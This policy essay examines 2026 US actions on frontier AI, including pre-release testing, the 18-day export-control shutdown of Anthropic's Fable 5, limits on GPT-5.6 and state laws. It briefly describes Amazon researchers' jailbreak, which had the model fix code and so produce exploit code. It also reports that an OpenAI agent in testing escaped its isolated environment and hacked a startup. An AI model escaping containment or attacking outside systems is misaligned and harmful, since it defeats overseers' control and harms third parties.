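*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets up a voluntary procedure. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models.

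The same order directs prosecutors to prioritize hacking and fraud committed with AI, as those who favor acting only against misuse recommend. It therefore adds a review before release to a policy of punishing crimes afterwards.

Commentators disagreed about how much the clause against licensing meant. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without authority from an existing or new statute. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that the order ruled out an "FDA for AI" while building the tests that such an agency would need. The America First Policy Institute saw the order as a more modest step that standardised the early-access programmes companies such as OpenAI already ran.

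### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to a few organisations for defensive security work and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

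Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read certain code and fix any flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

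On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a company source as saying that a call at 1 p.m. gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

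The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

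Anthropic later published tests of that claim in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all the models tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, in an open letter described in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

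The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

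### A capability, and no known attack

Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain and use the models, but he did not explain which uses he had in mind. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* comes closest to identifying an actual misuse. It reported a concern about Chinese access to Mythos, but Semafor could not establish which organisation had used the model or how it gained access.

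Asked in July whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told a House committee that the department had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026).

Judging by the public record, the government acted because of the model's capabilities and doubts about its safeguards. If it had acted only on misuse, it would have looked for someone to prosecute, but no official has named anyone. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards, but they did so while testing the model, and they reported what they found.

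### Whether using a model counts as an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send privately to one company to require a licence for a particular kind of transaction, with immediate effect. The department had used such letters before to block sales of AI chips. Kessler said other departments had not reviewed this one and did not need to.

The letter cited a rule on exports for military intelligence and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a legal essay in Harvard Law Review, suggests that the military intelligence rule was an odd choice because it concerns a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country.

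A more basic difficulty is that answering a user's question may not count as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreigner a model's weights would probably qualify. But a customer who only asks the model questions never receives the weights, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Officials could reply that rivals can still copy a model by distillation, which requires only its answers. The Harvard essay argues that this is unlikely to persuade a court, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner finished software as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

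In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's authority more plausible. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which might cover an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. But that would justify only blocking dangerous answers. To ban all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein also sees the House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act in January as a sign that export law had not traditionally covered remote use.

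On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. A legal technology company sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which left unresolved whether it had the authority to impose them.

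### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved, and OpenAI complied without a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", starting with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026).

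OpenAI announced the limited preview on 26 June and acknowledged that it was acting at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the company also objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default". News came on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

The June order had given officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, left out open models, and did not clearly define "state of the art". In November The Information reported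 that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) gives national security and the fact that the document was still changing as reasons for the secrecy. It also quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepts that officials may need to classify the test itself but sees no good reason to hide how the programme works. His distinction is sound, because publishing the test could show a hostile government what American agencies look for, while publishing deadlines and criteria would mainly help the companies that have to meet them.

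### Licensing in practice

The June order did not require developers to get permission for a release or penalise them for going ahead without it. But in an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He notes that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

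Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sets out the argument at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In his view, the system developed through several steps. The export controls showed other developers what could happen to a company that refused a request, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6. Conner thinks that a government may need the power to stop a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to a president holding that power without a statute, published rules or court review. Without these checks, a president could secretly give his own party early access to a model, for example, or hold back a company while letting through a competitor in which his family had invested.

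Some of the strongest opponents of AI regulation agree with him. Adam Thierer, who had praised America's "try-first" policy to Congress, told Semafor that the administration was devising a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) wrote that the secrecy violated the rule of law.

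The administration rejects the description. A White House official told CNBC that it does not provide approvals for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Kessler's testimony is harder to reconcile with a voluntary system, because he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order.

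That threat serves as the penalty, and the approvals for GPT-5.6 look very much like permission. The arrangement still differs from the licensing of medicines or reactors, because a developer may legally decline to take part and might face no consequences. Unlike a drug company, the developer also cannot look up the standard its product has to meet.

### Published duties in California and New York

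California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and later amended to resemble the California law, is due to take effect in January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal practice in 2026 |
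|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules appear | Statute | Statute | Published order, secret framework |
| Main duty before release | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | None in law; officials expect early access |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours | No published duty |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Export-control penalties for breaching a letter |
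| Power to stop a release | No | No | Used in June 2026 |

These laws do more than respond to misuse, but they are much milder than what happened to Anthropic. A developer that publishes its framework, follows it and reports honestly may release any model. New York's legislature first voted to forbid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

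For the same reason, neither law would have settled the argument over Fable. Anthropic had already publicly described its safeguards and warned that people would probably find ways around them. The dispute was over whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and both states leave that judgement to the developer.

The duties in these state measures are light enough that OpenAI wants them applied nationwide. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for Congress to write SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill into federal law and then override state rules. The White House tried in December and March to remove the states' rules, which were public, and by August it had its own framework, which hardly anyone could access.

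### What the episode is evidence for

Supporters of light regulation can argue that a brief intervention was enough. The controls lasted 18 days, GPT-5.6 reached the public within two weeks of its preview, and Congress did not have to create an agency. Anthropic added a stronger classifier and promised officials computing power for their tests and early access to future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

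The security gain was probably small, however. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have done the same work with several other models. The intervention also effectively continued after 30 June, as officials cleared GPT-5.6 and wrote a framework for later models. The method works only on models that a company hosts.

There is better evidence that waiting is hard to sustain. The administration opposed AI regulation on principle and had close allies in the industry, but it began to give up on waiting within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do. In July an OpenAI agent in testing escaped its isolated environment and hacked a startup. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that a Democrat and a Republican then introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act". Punishing misuse does little to address such a case, because no criminal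 user was involved.

But a policy can be right even if politicians lack the patience for it. Thierer could argue that officials panicked over a minor jailbreak, and the low rate of real attacks using AI-discovered flaws partly supports that view. The administration's hostility to Anthropic, which began with the dispute over military contracts, may explain some of its actions. But OpenAI had no such dispute and still had to limit its release, so hostility cannot be the whole explanation.

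The episode most strongly supports the view that improvised powers are less predictable than written ones. By one account, the government approved Fable and then forced it offline three days after its release. Anthropic had 90 minutes' warning and no published standard to meet, and the letter rested on a legal theory that no agency had previously applied to an AI model. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late June some people in the industry wished for Biden-style regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* recounts that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

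A statute would not have removed all this uncertainty. SB 1047 would have missed o1-mini, and a vague law can leave officials with as much discretion as no law at all. Being able to act quickly also has some value, and a legislature could not have responded to a serious jailbreak within a day. Anthropic and Conner accept that government should be able to block a dangerous release, but they want Congress to set the conditions. Democrats made large gains in the November elections, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional oversight in the coming year. It advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.
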